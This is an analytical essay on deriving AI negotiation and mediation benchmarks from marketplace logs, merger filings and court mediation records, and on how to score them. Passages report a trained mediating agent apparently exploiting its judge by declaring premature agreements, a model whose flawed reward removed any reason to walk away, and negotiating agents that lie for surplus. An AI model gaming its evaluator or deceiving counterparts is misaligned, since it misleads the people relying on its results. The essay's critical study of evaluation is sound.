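Researchers can avoid estimating limits by copying bargaining behavior directly. Green and Plunkett (2020), in *Optimal Bargaining on eBay using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on the public eBay data to act like human buyers and sellers. They trained an agent by trial and error to bargain against these imitations. According to the later version, *The Science of the Deal* (2022), as a buyer, the agent starts lower and haggles longer than humans do. As a seller, it treats an offer as a clue to the buyer's willingness to pay and to the item's appeal, which human sellers ignore.

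This is the most direct way to turn marketplace records into a playable test, but the imitations are most reliable when the agent does what people usually did. If few buyers opened at 10 percent of the list price, the network has few examples to learn from when an agent makes that offer.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the eBay research more loosely, to help choose measures such as how fast each side concedes, how long it keeps talking and whether its results differ between cheap and expensive items. The bargaining itself uses no eBay data. The 2,332 products come from CraigslistBargain's advertisements and from Amazon price histories, and a program draws the reservation values at random.

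The draws depend on each item's highest and lowest recorded price. A Craigslist advertisement has only one price, so the researchers use half of it as the low. For a bicycle advertised at $200, the seller's limit falls between $60 and $90 and the buyer's between $40 and $210. A simulated seller will therefore always accept less than half the advertised price. This helps produce possible deals, but it isn't based on how owners value their bicycles.

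Agents make offers through a fixed set of commands and send messages separately, so a program can tell a binding offer from a passing mention of a price. Five models played both roles against each other and themselves in 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3 did best. When a deal was possible, it closed 98.0 percent of negotiations as a buyer and 95.6 percent as a seller. In those deals, it took 47.2 percent of the surplus as a buyer and 77.0 percent as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then made fairly large concessions. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, took the smallest share of the surplus (24.3 percent) and closed the fewest deals (86.4 percent).

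Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse as a buyer of cheap items, taking 17 percent of the surplus when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30 percent when it was in the highest. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the two sides' limits, which was wider when the buyer's limit was high and left more room for mistakes. They also compare the result to eBay, where people behave differently with cheap and expensive goods, but the resemblance is probably superficial. On eBay, buyers of items under $50 are more likely to pay the asking price, and sellers to accept the first offer, because haggling over a few dollars isn't worth their time, a reason that doesn't apply to simulated buyers.

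The same environment can train models. Bergemann and colleagues first had two smaller Qwen3 models imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the smaller of the two then captured 40.8 percent of the surplus, up from 22.4 percent before training. When the team next trained the models by trial and error against GPT-4.1, the smaller one's share fell to 20.4 percent.

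This happened because the reward gave a model credit for the share of surplus it won, but zero on that component for either walking away or accepting a loss-making deal. The model therefore had no reason to prefer leaving, even when no good deal was possible. The effect on deal rates was even larger. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3 percent of possible deals at first, 49.3 percent after imitation, and 99.0 percent after subsequent trial and error. Human logs with failed negotiations could provide examples of when to stop, but this training used none.

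### How people and models concede

To compare models with people, researchers need to have both bargain over the same thing. The house-price role-play in *Language of Bargaining* makes this possible because it fixes the seller's limit at $225,000 and the buyer's at $235,000.

Some pairs in that experiment talked, while others could only type numbers. The agreed price averaged about $230,000 in both groups, halfway between the limits. But the pairs who talked made about 6 new offers per negotiation, compared with 18 for the others. They also reached agreement more often (97 percent compared with 90 percent) and settled within a much narrower range of prices. Talking seems to have helped them find the obvious compromise.

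Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of the same house, each against itself 100 times. When the models could use language, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the entire surplus. The typical price was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Three of the models, as sellers, often revealed their limit early, against instructions.

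Bargaining power also had little effect on the models' prices. Shah and colleagues wrote six versions of the exercise, giving one or both sides a better or worse alternative and more or less time. When the models had full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4.1-nano's, at the other end of the range, stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. A person who learned that the seller was desperate would probably offer less.

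The paper's measures of how each side concedes are less convincing. It fits an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round *x* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *d* is the middle of the curve, *b* is half the distance the offers travel, *a* is the speed of the change and *c* affects its timing. From the speed and the number of rounds, *T*, the paper calculates an index of rigidity:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|*a*| × *T*)

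The score is close to 1 when a negotiator makes nearly all of her concessions in one short burst, and close to 0 when she concedes steadily. Over five rounds, a speed of 2 gives 0.87 and a speed of 0.5 gives 0.47. Human buyers in the spoken version averaged 0.64, while GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.008 as a buyer.

But the paper also describes rigidity as the share of turns in which a negotiator refuses to move, which is a different measure. It also uses *d* for both the middle of the curve and the opening offer, which affects its claim that people open near the midpoint. *d* is $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers. If these were opening offers, buyers would have opened $1,000 above sellers and had nothing to negotiate. In the original experiment, some buyers opened as low as $170,000 and some sellers as high as $270,000.

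The paper also reports only about five rounds per negotiation, which is little data for a curve with four parameters, since such a curve can fit almost any four offers. For the people who could only type numbers, the paper reports an average of 5.1 rounds, although the original study counted 17.9 new offers. The settlement prices don't depend on the curve, so they are better evidence that these models bargained differently from people.

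Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to establish that. The wide gap between GPT-4o-mini and the strongest models in TERMS-Bench contradicts their conclusion.

### Small stakes, one price and other buyers

Marketplace logs could provide a better human baseline than laboratory experiments because the people in them were spending their own money. The logs are also large enough to show rare behavior, and they include negotiations that failed. But Backus and Tadelis acknowledge that eBay's stakes are low compared with other bargained transactions. Behavior also changes around $50, which is a reason not to assume that people negotiate over a company the way they haggle over a used camera.

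Some haggling habits carry over from one setting to another. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Larsen, Keniston and colleagues (2021) found a preference for splitting the difference in seven settings, including auto-rickshaw fares, insurance claims for injuries and international tariffs. A simulated negotiator that never split the difference would therefore be unrealistic in many kinds of price negotiation.

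Offer logs leave out most of the conversation between buyers and sellers, and what they write can affect whether they reach a deal. Until May 2016, eBay's German site didn't let people attach messages to their offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) used the change as a natural experiment, in a sample where negotiations typically succeeded 44 percent of the time. According to Backus and Tadelis, being able to send messages raised the chance of success by 7 percent for those who did. The effect took about four weeks to build up, as sellers learned what to write. Experienced sellers were polite without gushing and warned buyers about unexpected fees. Even with messages, the parties were settling only the price of one item, so these logs don't show trade-offs between terms, such as accepting a later delivery date in return for a longer warranty.

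The logs also record a busy market as separate pairs of buyers and sellers. On Mercari, a seller who agreed to a discount changed the price on the public listing, so anyone could buy the item before the buyer who had negotiated the discount. Buyers could also keep looking at other listings while they waited for a reply. In Kuno's model of the market for used iPhones, preventing this search leads sellers to raise their list prices. As with the Torquay tariff talks, a test that replays a single pair leaves out the other parties.

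## Merger filings and civil dispute files

Merger filings and civil dispute files cover far fewer negotiations than marketplace logs, but they describe the parties' reasons and often the other people involved. Most date from after the talks ended, so they rely heavily on hindsight.

When an American public company asks its shareholders to vote on a sale, it sends them a proxy statement with a section called "Background of the Merger". This section recounts, with dates, who approached whom, what they bid and what the board decided. According to *Practical Tips for Preparing the Background of the Merger Section* (2026), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, federal rules require the company to describe material contacts and negotiations over the previous two years, including those with other potential buyers. The company should also identify who started them.

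### How lawyers write up a deal

The account starts as a log of calls, meetings and offers that one member of the deal team keeps. *Preparing the "Background of the Merger" Section in Merger Proxy Statement* (Hu, Hammond and Curvino, 2023) recommends that lawyers then interview the participants and check the draft against the board's minutes. The directors review the result, and the buyer's lawyers should check the passages about their client.

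Companies have good reasons to write merger filings carefully. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, may ask why a term changed or why talks with another bidder ended. Delaware courts defer more to a board if fully informed shareholders approved the sale, so lawyers who sue on shareholders' behalf look for omissions in the filing. They can demand the board's papers and compare them with the filing line by line.

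But the law doesn't require filings to recount every step of a negotiation, and some have left out facts that a benchmark designer would need. Hu and colleagues describe litigation over the sale of the software company Mindbody, where someone on the company's side had told a private-equity buyer what price might be acceptable. The court treated this undisclosed tip as material, and a designer working from the filing would have given the buyer too little information. In another case, a filing described a potential buyer as "equivocal and unresponsive" when that buyer had walked away only after the company gave it a 24-hour ultimatum, so a designer would have misread why it left.

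The filing can also influence the negotiation. Hu and colleagues advise the parties to consider, before they act, how each step will read in the filing. A board may therefore contact a second bidder partly to show shareholders that it looked for one. The dates in a filing can also be revised. According to the text on Boardroom Alpha, a supplement to the filing of FONAR, a medical-imaging company, apparently changed the date when two executives began considering a buyout from December to June 2021.

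### Offers in 841 acquisitions

Liu, Officer and Tu (2023), in *Negotiation, auction, or negotiauction?!*, read the filings for 841 acquisitions announced from 2005 to 2019, worth more than $5 billion on average. They recorded who initiated each deal, when the winner signed a confidentiality agreement, and the date and price of every bid and counteroffer in the private phase, for a total of 5,281 offers. They also recorded whether the seller had agreed to negotiate with only one bidder for a time, and whether it could seek better offers after signing the merger agreement.

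The sample contains only completed deals, but the threat of lawsuits probably makes the accounts fairly reliable. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that shareholders challenged more than 95 percent of deals worth over $500 million between 2010 and 2012.

The company dealt with only one potential buyer in 28 percent of the sales, two to seven in 37 percent, and eight or more in 35 percent. Only about a quarter of the sales still had a rival bidder in the final stage. A simulation with one buyer would therefore suit the end of most deals, but it would leave out the earlier decision about which buyers to keep talking to.

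The typical sale took 144 days from first contact to public announcement. The winner's first bid averaged 28.6 percent above the share price before first contact, and the final price averaged 38.2 percent above it. For a $50 share, that would mean a first bid of about $64 and a final price of about $69. The median final premium was 35 to 36 percent whether the winner made three, four, five or six offers.

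Some common behavior in these deals would break the rules of TERMS-Bench, where a party must accept, leave or name a price, and can't take back a concession. Sellers usually replied that a bid undervalued the company but didn't name a figure, and 56 percent never made a counteroffer. About 17 percent of revised bids were lower than the bidder's previous one, which can happen when a buyer finds a problem in the company's records.

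When a seller did make a counteroffer, the buyer matched it 27 percent of the time and refused to raise its bid 8 percent of the time. In the other 65 percent, the final price was between the buyer's last bid and the counteroffer. Liu and colleagues compare this to splitting the difference on eBay, but the 65 percent includes any price between the two, not just the midpoint. For example, if a buyer had bid $60 and the seller had asked for $70, a final price of $61 would count.

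The seller's alternatives seem to matter more than the number of rounds. Some companies put themselves up for sale, contacted at least eight potential buyers and attracted only one bidder. They received premiums about 15 percentage points lower than companies that a buyer approached for one-on-one talks. A simulation that used the same bids but changed who made the first approach would therefore misrepresent the seller's bargaining position.

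A low opening bid isn't always best for the buyer. *Unravelling Bidding Strategies in M&A Transactions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study in which higher first offers led to higher final premiums but not to a worse stock-market reaction for the buyer. When the seller had initiated the sale, buyers who opened high got a better reaction. The researchers suggest that a strong offer can persuade a willing seller to stop looking for other bidders. A benchmark that scored buyers only on price would penalize this strategy.

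### An illustration: turning one filing into a simulation

None of the works cited here describes an agent benchmark built from merger filings. The following example shows how a designer could build one from the proxy statement of Cubic, an American defence and transport-technology company. Nobody has tested an agent on this example.

In September 2020 the investment firm Elliott told Cubic that it had built a large stake and wanted to buy the company together with Veritas, a private-equity firm. On September 22 Veritas bid $60.00 a share.

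The designer first has to choose a cut-off date. The evening of September 22 works well because the bid has arrived and the board hasn't answered it. The designer then has to remove everything after that date and edit the remaining text, because the filing's label for the $60.00 bid, "Veritas Initial Proposal", reveals that others followed. Later entries also need editing if the simulation releases them day by day. The entry for September 28, for example, describes an approach by another company and includes the fact that nothing came of it.

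The next step is to separate what everyone knew from what only one side knew.

| Fact on the evening of September 22 | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| The shares closed at $44.37 on September 18, $59.56 on September 21 and $54.73 on September 22 | Everyone |
| Elliott has an economic interest of about 15 percent and wants to buy Cubic with a partner | Everyone |
| The board has adopted a plan to deter anyone from taking control without its approval | Everyone |
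| Veritas has bid $60.00, subject to checking Cubic's records | Cubic and the bidders |
| Cubic's five-year financial projections | Cubic and its advisers |
| Another company has asked about a possible deal | Cubic, its advisers and that company |
| The highest price Veritas would pay | The bidders |

A bid's premium depends on which day's share price it is measured against. A bid of $60.00 was 35 percent above the price on September 18 but only 10 percent above the price on September 22, because Elliott had announced its interest between those dates. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring every premium against the share price on the day before the first private contact.

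The agent could play Cubic's board, since the filing describes the board's meetings but not those of Veritas. A second model or a program would play Veritas and Elliott. Cubic's bank would carry messages, and a script would introduce the other interested companies on the dates they appeared. The script would fail if the agent contacted them earlier than the real board did, because nobody knows how they would have replied.

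On each turn, the board could:

- accept the bid
- reject it, with or without naming a price
- let Veritas examine the company's records, on conditions
- look for other buyers
- end the talks and stay independent

Veritas could raise, hold, lower or withdraw its bid, or publish it to pressure the board. These moves come partly from the filing and partly from what bidders commonly do.

In the actual negotiation, the board rejected the $60.00 bid without naming a price. It said it would consider opening its records if Veritas raised the bid substantially. Veritas heard this on September 28 and offered a range of $65.00 to $67.50 the next day. The board decided that the range "did not include a price at which the Board was willing to transact", but agreed to share information in the hope of a better bid. The merger agreement in the filing sets a price of $70.00.

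The designer still has to guess both reservation values. If the board's statement was accurate, its limit at the end of September was above $67.50. When it signed, it was willing to take $70.00. The board may have changed its mind in between, and the statement comes from a document meant to show shareholders that it bargained hard. Veritas was willing to pay at least $70.00, but the price doesn't show how much higher it would have gone.

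The second guess greatly affects the score. Suppose the designer sets the board's limit at $68 and Veritas's at $72. A sale at $70 then gives Cubic half of the $4 surplus. If Veritas's limit is $78 instead, the same sale gives Cubic $2 of a $10 surplus, or 20 percent. The designer would also have to guess how Veritas would respond to moves that the board never made. A model might also reproduce the deal's actual price from its training data.

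### From a court database to a mediation

Civil disputes involve a different kind of negotiation, in which a neutral mediator helps the parties settle an existing conflict. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a simulation built from 330 disputes in a database that China's Supreme People's Court published. The database describes the disputes and how they were resolved, but omits the mediation dialogue to protect privacy.

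One entry concerns a government-managed flat. In 2009 Sun agreed to transfer the right to use it to Gong for 6,700 yuan per square metre. Gong paid and took possession, but the formal transfer stalled, and in 2023 the local government banned such transfers. Sun sued to get the flat back. The mediation came to focus mainly on how large a refund would be fair. The mediators inspected the flat, looked at similar private homes and suggested a reference price of 20,000 yuan per square metre. Both sides accepted the refund terms, and Sun withdrew the lawsuit.

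To make such an entry playable, GPT-4o extracts the type of dispute, the parties, the established facts and the points in dispute. It also puts the relevant laws into a standard form. The original summary serves as the brief. The researchers then check the results by hand. Each case has between two and six parties.

One of the facts extracted from the flat case mentions estimating "a reasonable refund amount". This reveals that the solution is a refund, which the original parties worked out only during the mediation. The extracted facts leave out the 20,000 yuan, so the simulated mediator has to come up with its own figure.

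The simulation has five stages:

1. Preliminary: everyone receives the brief.
2. Statement: the parties and the mediator introduce themselves, and the parties state their claims.
3. Option generation: the mediator receives the extracted facts, which stand in for an investigation. It then lists the points in dispute and the relevant laws, and proposes a solution.
4. Bargaining: the parties accept the proposal, object to it or suggest alternatives, normally for up to five rounds.
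5. Closure: the mediator writes a final solution, and each party accepts it, rejects it or remains undecided.

A mediation succeeds only if every party accepts. Each simulated party also rates its own satisfaction on a five-level scale from 0 to 4. A judging model reads the transcript and uses the same scale to rate how far the parties agree and how likely they are to end up in court. The average is then converted to a score out of 100. For example, if one party's satisfaction is medium (2) and the other's is high (3), the satisfaction score is 2.5 ÷ 4 × 100 = 62.5.

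### Agreement without satisfaction

Chen and colleagues gave the parties different styles of handling conflict and ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations. The table shows the results for disputes in which everyone had the same style.

| Style of all parties | Success | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned style | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
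| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

The accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests first, nearly always settled but were less satisfied than the collaborating ones. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", in which the parties agree outwardly while their own needs remain unmet. As with the catering contracts, counting agreements would not show the difference.

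The finding is weak evidence about people, because the prompts partly build in the result. The researchers tell accommodating parties to neglect their own interests, then ask whether the outcome meets their needs. The rating scale's description of "low" satisfaction even includes outwardly accepting the result while privately regretting it.

The effect also depends on the model. The table shows results from DeepSeek-V3. When GLM-4-Plus played the parties, the accommodating ones scored 68.0 for satisfaction, slightly above the 66.9 for those with no assigned style. Chen and colleagues say the finding was reproduced, but these figures give it little support.

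The judging model's agreement with legal experts was 0.67 for litigation risk but only 0.36 for satisfaction, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other about as little on satisfaction (0.34), so small differences in that score shouldn't carry much weight.

Chen and colleagues also asked legal experts to compare 20 simulated mediations with human versions of the same disputes. On most of the 18 qualities they compared, such as the clarity of the parties' claims, the experts usually rated the two versions equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that the simulations are largely indistinguishable from real mediation. But other legal experts had reconstructed the human versions from the case descriptions, so the comparison shows that the model writes a plausible mediation about as well as a lawyer does.

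The recorded outcome barely affects the scoring. AgentMediation compares the mediator's list of disputed points and relevant laws with the case file, but it doesn't compare the settlement with the actual one. Even with a legal search tool, the best models found only about 36 percent of the laws that experts had listed.

### Dialogues rebuilt from books

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark from 972 cases in 15 published books on mediation in China. The cases include family quarrels, unpaid wages and disputes between neighbours. The researchers report that the books preserve some of the participants' actual words, but the benchmark's dialogues are not transcripts.

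A chain of language models produces the dialogues. The first rewrites each case in a standard format, removing the mediator's name and title and making every mediator a man. The second adds relevant laws. The third extracts the people involved and the final agreement. The fourth writes a full dialogue in which each of the mediator's turns uses one of 11 labelled strategies, and a fifth labels the parties' attitudes. Wei and colleagues also use language models to play the parties when they test a mediating agent.

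The basic facts and the agreement therefore come from published accounts, while a model wrote the dialogue. Human raters gave the rebuilt dialogues 8.98 out of 10 for fidelity, which here means how well they matched the written cases. The model also chose among the mediation strategies, and its instructions said that mediation typically starts with understanding the situation and ends with an agreement. It is therefore doubtful that the sequence of strategies reflects the choices of professional mediators, as Wei and colleagues believe.

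ProMediConv's main contribution is a measure of how much each party's attitude changes. It has four levels:

- 0: the party denies any responsibility
- 1: it admits some facts but resists full responsibility
- 2: it accepts mediation and argues over details
- 3: it accepts the resolution

The score, Mean Attribute Difference (MAD), is the final level minus the initial level, averaged over the parties in each case and then over all cases.

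In one example, Mr Li's cats bite Mrs Qiu while she is walking her dog. One simulated mediation takes 14 turns, and both parties move from denial to acceptance, which gives a MAD of 3. In another, which takes 12 turns, the mediator announces an agreement while Mr Li still admits only partial responsibility and Mrs Qiu is still arguing about her costs. They have reached levels 1 and 2, so the MAD is 1.5. The benchmark's judge counted both mediations as complete successes, but Wei and colleagues call the second a "short-cut resolution".

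Their own mediating agent may have learned to exploit the same weakness. Training by trial and error raised its success rate from 76.9 to 90.7 percent but its MAD only from 0.97 to 0.99. As in the Con Edison study, the model that judged success also supplied the reward during training.

MAD is a better check on whether the parties have agreed. In a sample of the tests, it correlated at 0.74 with the success rate as judged by experienced human mediators. But it doesn't measure fairness. If Mrs Qiu had agreed to pay all her own medical bills to keep the peace, she would have reached level 3, just as she would with full compensation.

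### Failure, private limits and later consequences

Merger filings describe many rejected bids and bidders who dropped out during successful sales. They seldom describe a sale that failed completely, because a board that rejects every bidder has no merger to put to a vote. The dispute material contains even less about failure. The court database describes how each dispute was resolved, and the prompt used to generate ProMediConv's dialogues includes an agreement. Simulated mediations often fail, but neither benchmark has recorded failures to compare them with.

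Neither merger filings nor civil dispute files include the parties' private limits, but a designer has more information for estimating them in a dispute. A party that refuses to settle usually goes to court, so its limit depends largely on what it expects there. Suppose a woman is suing for 100,000 yuan, both sides think she has a 60 percent chance of winning, and each would spend 10,000 yuan on a trial. She expects 60,000 minus her costs, so she should accept any settlement above 50,000. The defendant expects to lose 60,000 plus his costs, so he should pay anything up to 70,000.

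If she thinks her chance is 90 percent instead, she will want at least 80,000 and no settlement will suit both sides. The case file can help a designer estimate the chance of winning, but it rarely shows what each party believed. It also leaves out how much either wanted to avoid a public trial.

Later consequences are hard to include in either kind of test. The record of the flat dispute ends with Sun withdrawing the lawsuit and doesn't show whether anyone paid the refund. AgentMediation's litigation risk is a model's prediction, with no later court record to check it against.

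Mergers leave a longer record of offers, but the price can fall during the talks. The M&A Lawyer (2025) describes TC Energy's purchase of the pipeline company Columbia. TC Energy first offered $26 a share. After news of the talks leaked, Columbia's finance chief told TC Energy that the board wanted a quick sale. TC Energy cut its offer to $25.50 and reportedly threatened to announce that the deal was off, which would have broken an agreement between the companies. Columbia accepted the lower offer.

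Shareholders sued, and a Delaware court ordered TC Energy to pay $199.2 million, but a higher court later overturned that judgment. A benchmark could therefore score the 50-cent cut as a success at signing, an expensive mistake after the trial, and a success again after the appeal.

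## Is the recorded deal a fair standard for scoring?

The obvious standard for scoring an agent in a benchmark built from deal records is the recorded outcome, because real people accepted those terms. A designer could instead infer what each party wanted and calculate what the agent's deal would have been worth to its side, or have experts write a rubric for a good deal or a good draft. An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so the choice partly determines what the benchmark measures.

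A test has construct validity if it measures the skill it names. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4 percent presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself.

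Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the ability being tested and measuring its parts separately. Negotiating skill includes getting a good price, finding trades that help both sides, and knowing when to leave. The three standards measure different things, and an agent can do well on each of them without much skill.

| Standard | What a high score shows | How to earn it without negotiating well |
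|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the recorded outcome | The agent reproduces what these parties did | Remember the deal from training data, or propose a typical price and stick to it |
| Payoff under inferred preferences | The deal is valuable to the agent's side, if the designer inferred the preferences correctly | Exploit a wrong guess about what a party wants, or a counterpart that gives in too easily |
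| Expert rubric | The work has the features that the experts listed | Cover every likely point at length, or accept all the other side's changes when many criteria call for acceptance |

### One price and three possible buyers

Suppose a file records the sale of a machine for $100. The seller would have taken $80, and an agent playing the seller gets $104. The file doesn't include the most the buyer would have paid, which is needed to judge whether the agent did better than the original seller.

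| Buyer's maximum | Surplus | Seller's share at $100 | Seller's share at $104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $40 | 50% | 60% |
| $105 | $25 | 80% | 96% |
| $102 | $22 | 91% | None, because the real buyer would have refused |

A score for closeness to $100 penalises the agent equally in all three cases. If the buyer's maximum was $120 or $105, the agent loses points for getting a better price than the original seller did. If it was $102, the agent deserves a penalty, but the $4 error understates the damage, since holding out for $104 would have lost the seller a sale worth $20 to her. Prices of $96 and $104 also get the same score, although any seller would prefer $104.

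A payoff score can instead reward a deal that the real buyer would have turned down, if the designer sets the simulated buyer's limit too high. Suppose the real buyer would pay at most $102, but the designer guessed $120. An agent that sells at $104 is then scored as getting 60 percent of the surplus. Offer logs can put bounds on buyers' limits, as in the eBay research, but they rarely determine them exactly.

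Scoring against the recorded deal still requires guessing what the parties value when a deal has more than one term. If the recorded contract is for $100 with delivery in 30 days, a designer has to decide whether $104 with delivery in 30 days is closer to it than $100 with delivery in 40 days. That depends on how much the parties care about a ten-day delay.

Closeness to the recorded deal is a sensible standard for forecasting. A mediator may want to know where a claim for unpaid wages is likely to settle, and a model whose predictions come close to past settlements would be useful for that. But negotiating a better settlement is a different skill from predicting the likely one.

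### Why the original deal may be a poor model

The people who signed the deal may have missed a better one. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on this problem. People with compatible interests often settled on terms worse for both sides than another option they could easily have chosen, sometimes even when they knew their interests matched.

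An employer and a new recruit might both prefer a September start. If each assumes the other wants June, they may compromise on July. An agent that asked about dates and agreed on September would be further from the recorded deal, even though both sides would be happier. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of negotiators overlooked completely compatible interests. Those who learned early what the other side wanted earned more than those who learned it later.

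In *PieArena*, a more recent example, pairs of business students negotiated a job offer and created an average of 87.4 percent of the largest possible total surplus across 23 negotiations. Two copies of GPT-5 created 96 percent in the same exercise. Scoring the model by its closeness to the students' contracts could penalise it for creating more value. All this evidence comes from exercises in which researchers set the payoffs. Professionals with more time and more at stake may waste less of the surplus, but a contract file doesn't contain the payoffs needed to check.

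The recorded deal is also only one of several that the same parties might have reached. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, had models haggle over a camera. As the buyer, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $444.60 when the seller opened at $550, $432.10 when the seller opened at $520, and $422.60 when the buyer made the first offer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, paid slightly more when it went first. These are old models, but a real negotiation could also have ended differently with another opening number, and the file records only the opening that was used.

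It is also hard to tell whose skill produced a recorded price. *On the Relative Importance of Individual-Level Characteristics and Dyadic Interaction Effects* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants negotiated with a series of counterparts while, elsewhere, their twins negotiated with the counterparts' twins. This let the researchers observe roughly the same pairing twice without the first negotiation affecting the second. The pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. A seller's high price may therefore be due more to her pairing with that buyer than to her general ability.

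*Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (2023) found that people's behavior was largely consistent from one partner to the next. But someone can bargain in the same style every time and still get very different prices. A benchmark would need many deals by the same person to use their results as a professional standard.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they judge court work by who won. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favors its side. A good settlement offer can likewise fail because the other side's insurer refuses to pay.

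### The deals missing from the archive

Signed contracts also leave out failed talks. An online experiment on drug pricing, *The impact of reimbursement negotiations on cost and availability of new pharmaceuticals*, suggests how many could be missing. The researchers randomly paired offers from participants acting as regulators and drug sellers. In 61 percent of the pairs, the regulator was willing to pay at least as much as the seller would accept, but only 63 percent of those pairs ended in a trade.

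Out of 100 such pairs, about 38 would therefore make a deal, 23 would miss a deal that was possible, and 39 would have no deal to make. An archive of signed contracts would contain only the 38. The pairs didn't talk, so real negotiators might reach a deal in some of the 23 cases, but the archive would still have no example of a negotiation that should have failed.

An agent tested only on the 38 negotiations would never need to walk away. It could accept every offer and match the archive's record of agreement every time. The same agent could lose its client a lot of money in the other 62.

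Designers are likely to use signed contracts anyway because so many are public. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed took all their test items from readily accessible datasets. In their example, exams that ban calculators mostly use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on those exams alone won't predict how it handles harder numbers. A benchmark of signed contracts could overstate an agent's judgment in the same way.

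### What parties say they want

The payoff standard would solve many of these problems if the designer knew what the parties wanted. But negotiators have good reasons to exaggerate. Suppose a supplier writes that payment within 30 days is "essential". Faster payment is actually worth only $2,000 to the supplier, which plans to give up the demand in return for a price increase worth $10,000.

A language model that takes the letter literally might value faster payment at $12,000. An agent that won faster payment but gave up the price increase would then outscore one that did the reverse, $12,000 to $10,000, even though its deal would leave the real supplier $8,000 worse off.

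Benac and colleagues' climate games are open to this kind of error because the pipeline treats each position paper as a statement of the party's preferences. Their results also show how much the payoffs affect the ranking of negotiating methods. They compared three ways of valuing a half-finished set of deals. The pessimistic method assumes other parties may bring about some harmful goals anyway, while the short-sighted method counts only the payoff so far. The optimistic method assumes the goals a party wants will eventually be achieved, so it avoids new commitments that could bring losses.

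The table shows how much each method gained or lost, compared with no negotiation, when the parties' interests were strongly opposed. The first two columns come from synthetic games.

| Method | Mostly positive payoffs | Mostly negative payoffs | Climate games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +53.7 | −185.8 | +26.6 |
| Short-sighted | +46.9 | +5.7 | +18.9 |
| Optimistic | −260.5 | +12.4 | −82.7 |

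The pessimistic method drops from first place to last when the payoffs become mostly negative. The climate games have mostly positive payoffs, perhaps partly because countries write more in their position papers about what they want than about what they fear. If the participants left out many of their objections, the best method for the game might be the worst for the negotiation they had in mind. The method's lead in the climate games is also weak evidence, because there are only five games and the margins of error for the top two methods overlap.

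These figures add up the payoffs of all the parties, so a method can score well while leaving some countries worse off than if they had not taken part. The total may suit a researcher who cares about the overall benefit, but a country choosing a negotiator would want to see its own payoff.

Even an accurate record of what a party would pay can leave out other things it cares about. Oh and colleagues asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiation dialogues and choose the better one. A score based only on profit predicted their choices with an accuracy of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A broader score reached 0.80. It combined the buyer's share of the surplus, how far the price fell from the seller's opening price, and how closely the product matched what the buyer wanted.

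The broader score had an advantage because the researchers chose its weights to fit people's judgments. It also creates a new way to score well without skill, since a buyer could score higher just because the seller opened at a higher price. Suppose a camera costs the seller $300 and the buyer pays $450. The buyer has achieved 25 percent of the possible price reduction if the seller opened at $500, but 50 percent if the seller opened at $600.

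Payoffs may also leave out how the other side will feel about dealing with the agent again. In *PieArena*, model judges rated each agent's reputation as well as how often it lied. Agents with a better reputation than their opponent tended to take a smaller share of the surplus, and the effect was about as large as the benefit of lying more. A company might accept a worse reputation in return for a larger share in a one-off sale, but probably not with a supplier it needs every month. In that case, a payoff that measures only the signed deal would lead the company to choose the wrong agent.

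### How far experts and model judges agree

Rubrics let experts reward things that are hard to price, such as clear drafting or a sensible concession. This works only if competent experts would give similar grades. Many benchmarks use a language model to apply the rubric, in which case the model's grades also need to match the experts'.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested this for legal research by having three attorneys and three models grade 341 rubric items. The table compares the results with those from two negotiation studies. Chen and colleagues and *Legal Research Bench* measured agreement beyond chance, while the *PieArena* figures are correlations, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

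| Source | What the graders judged | Agreement among people | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Parties' satisfaction after mediation | 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| Chen and colleagues | Risk of a lawsuit after mediation | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| *PieArena* | Lies | 0.64 | 0.76 |
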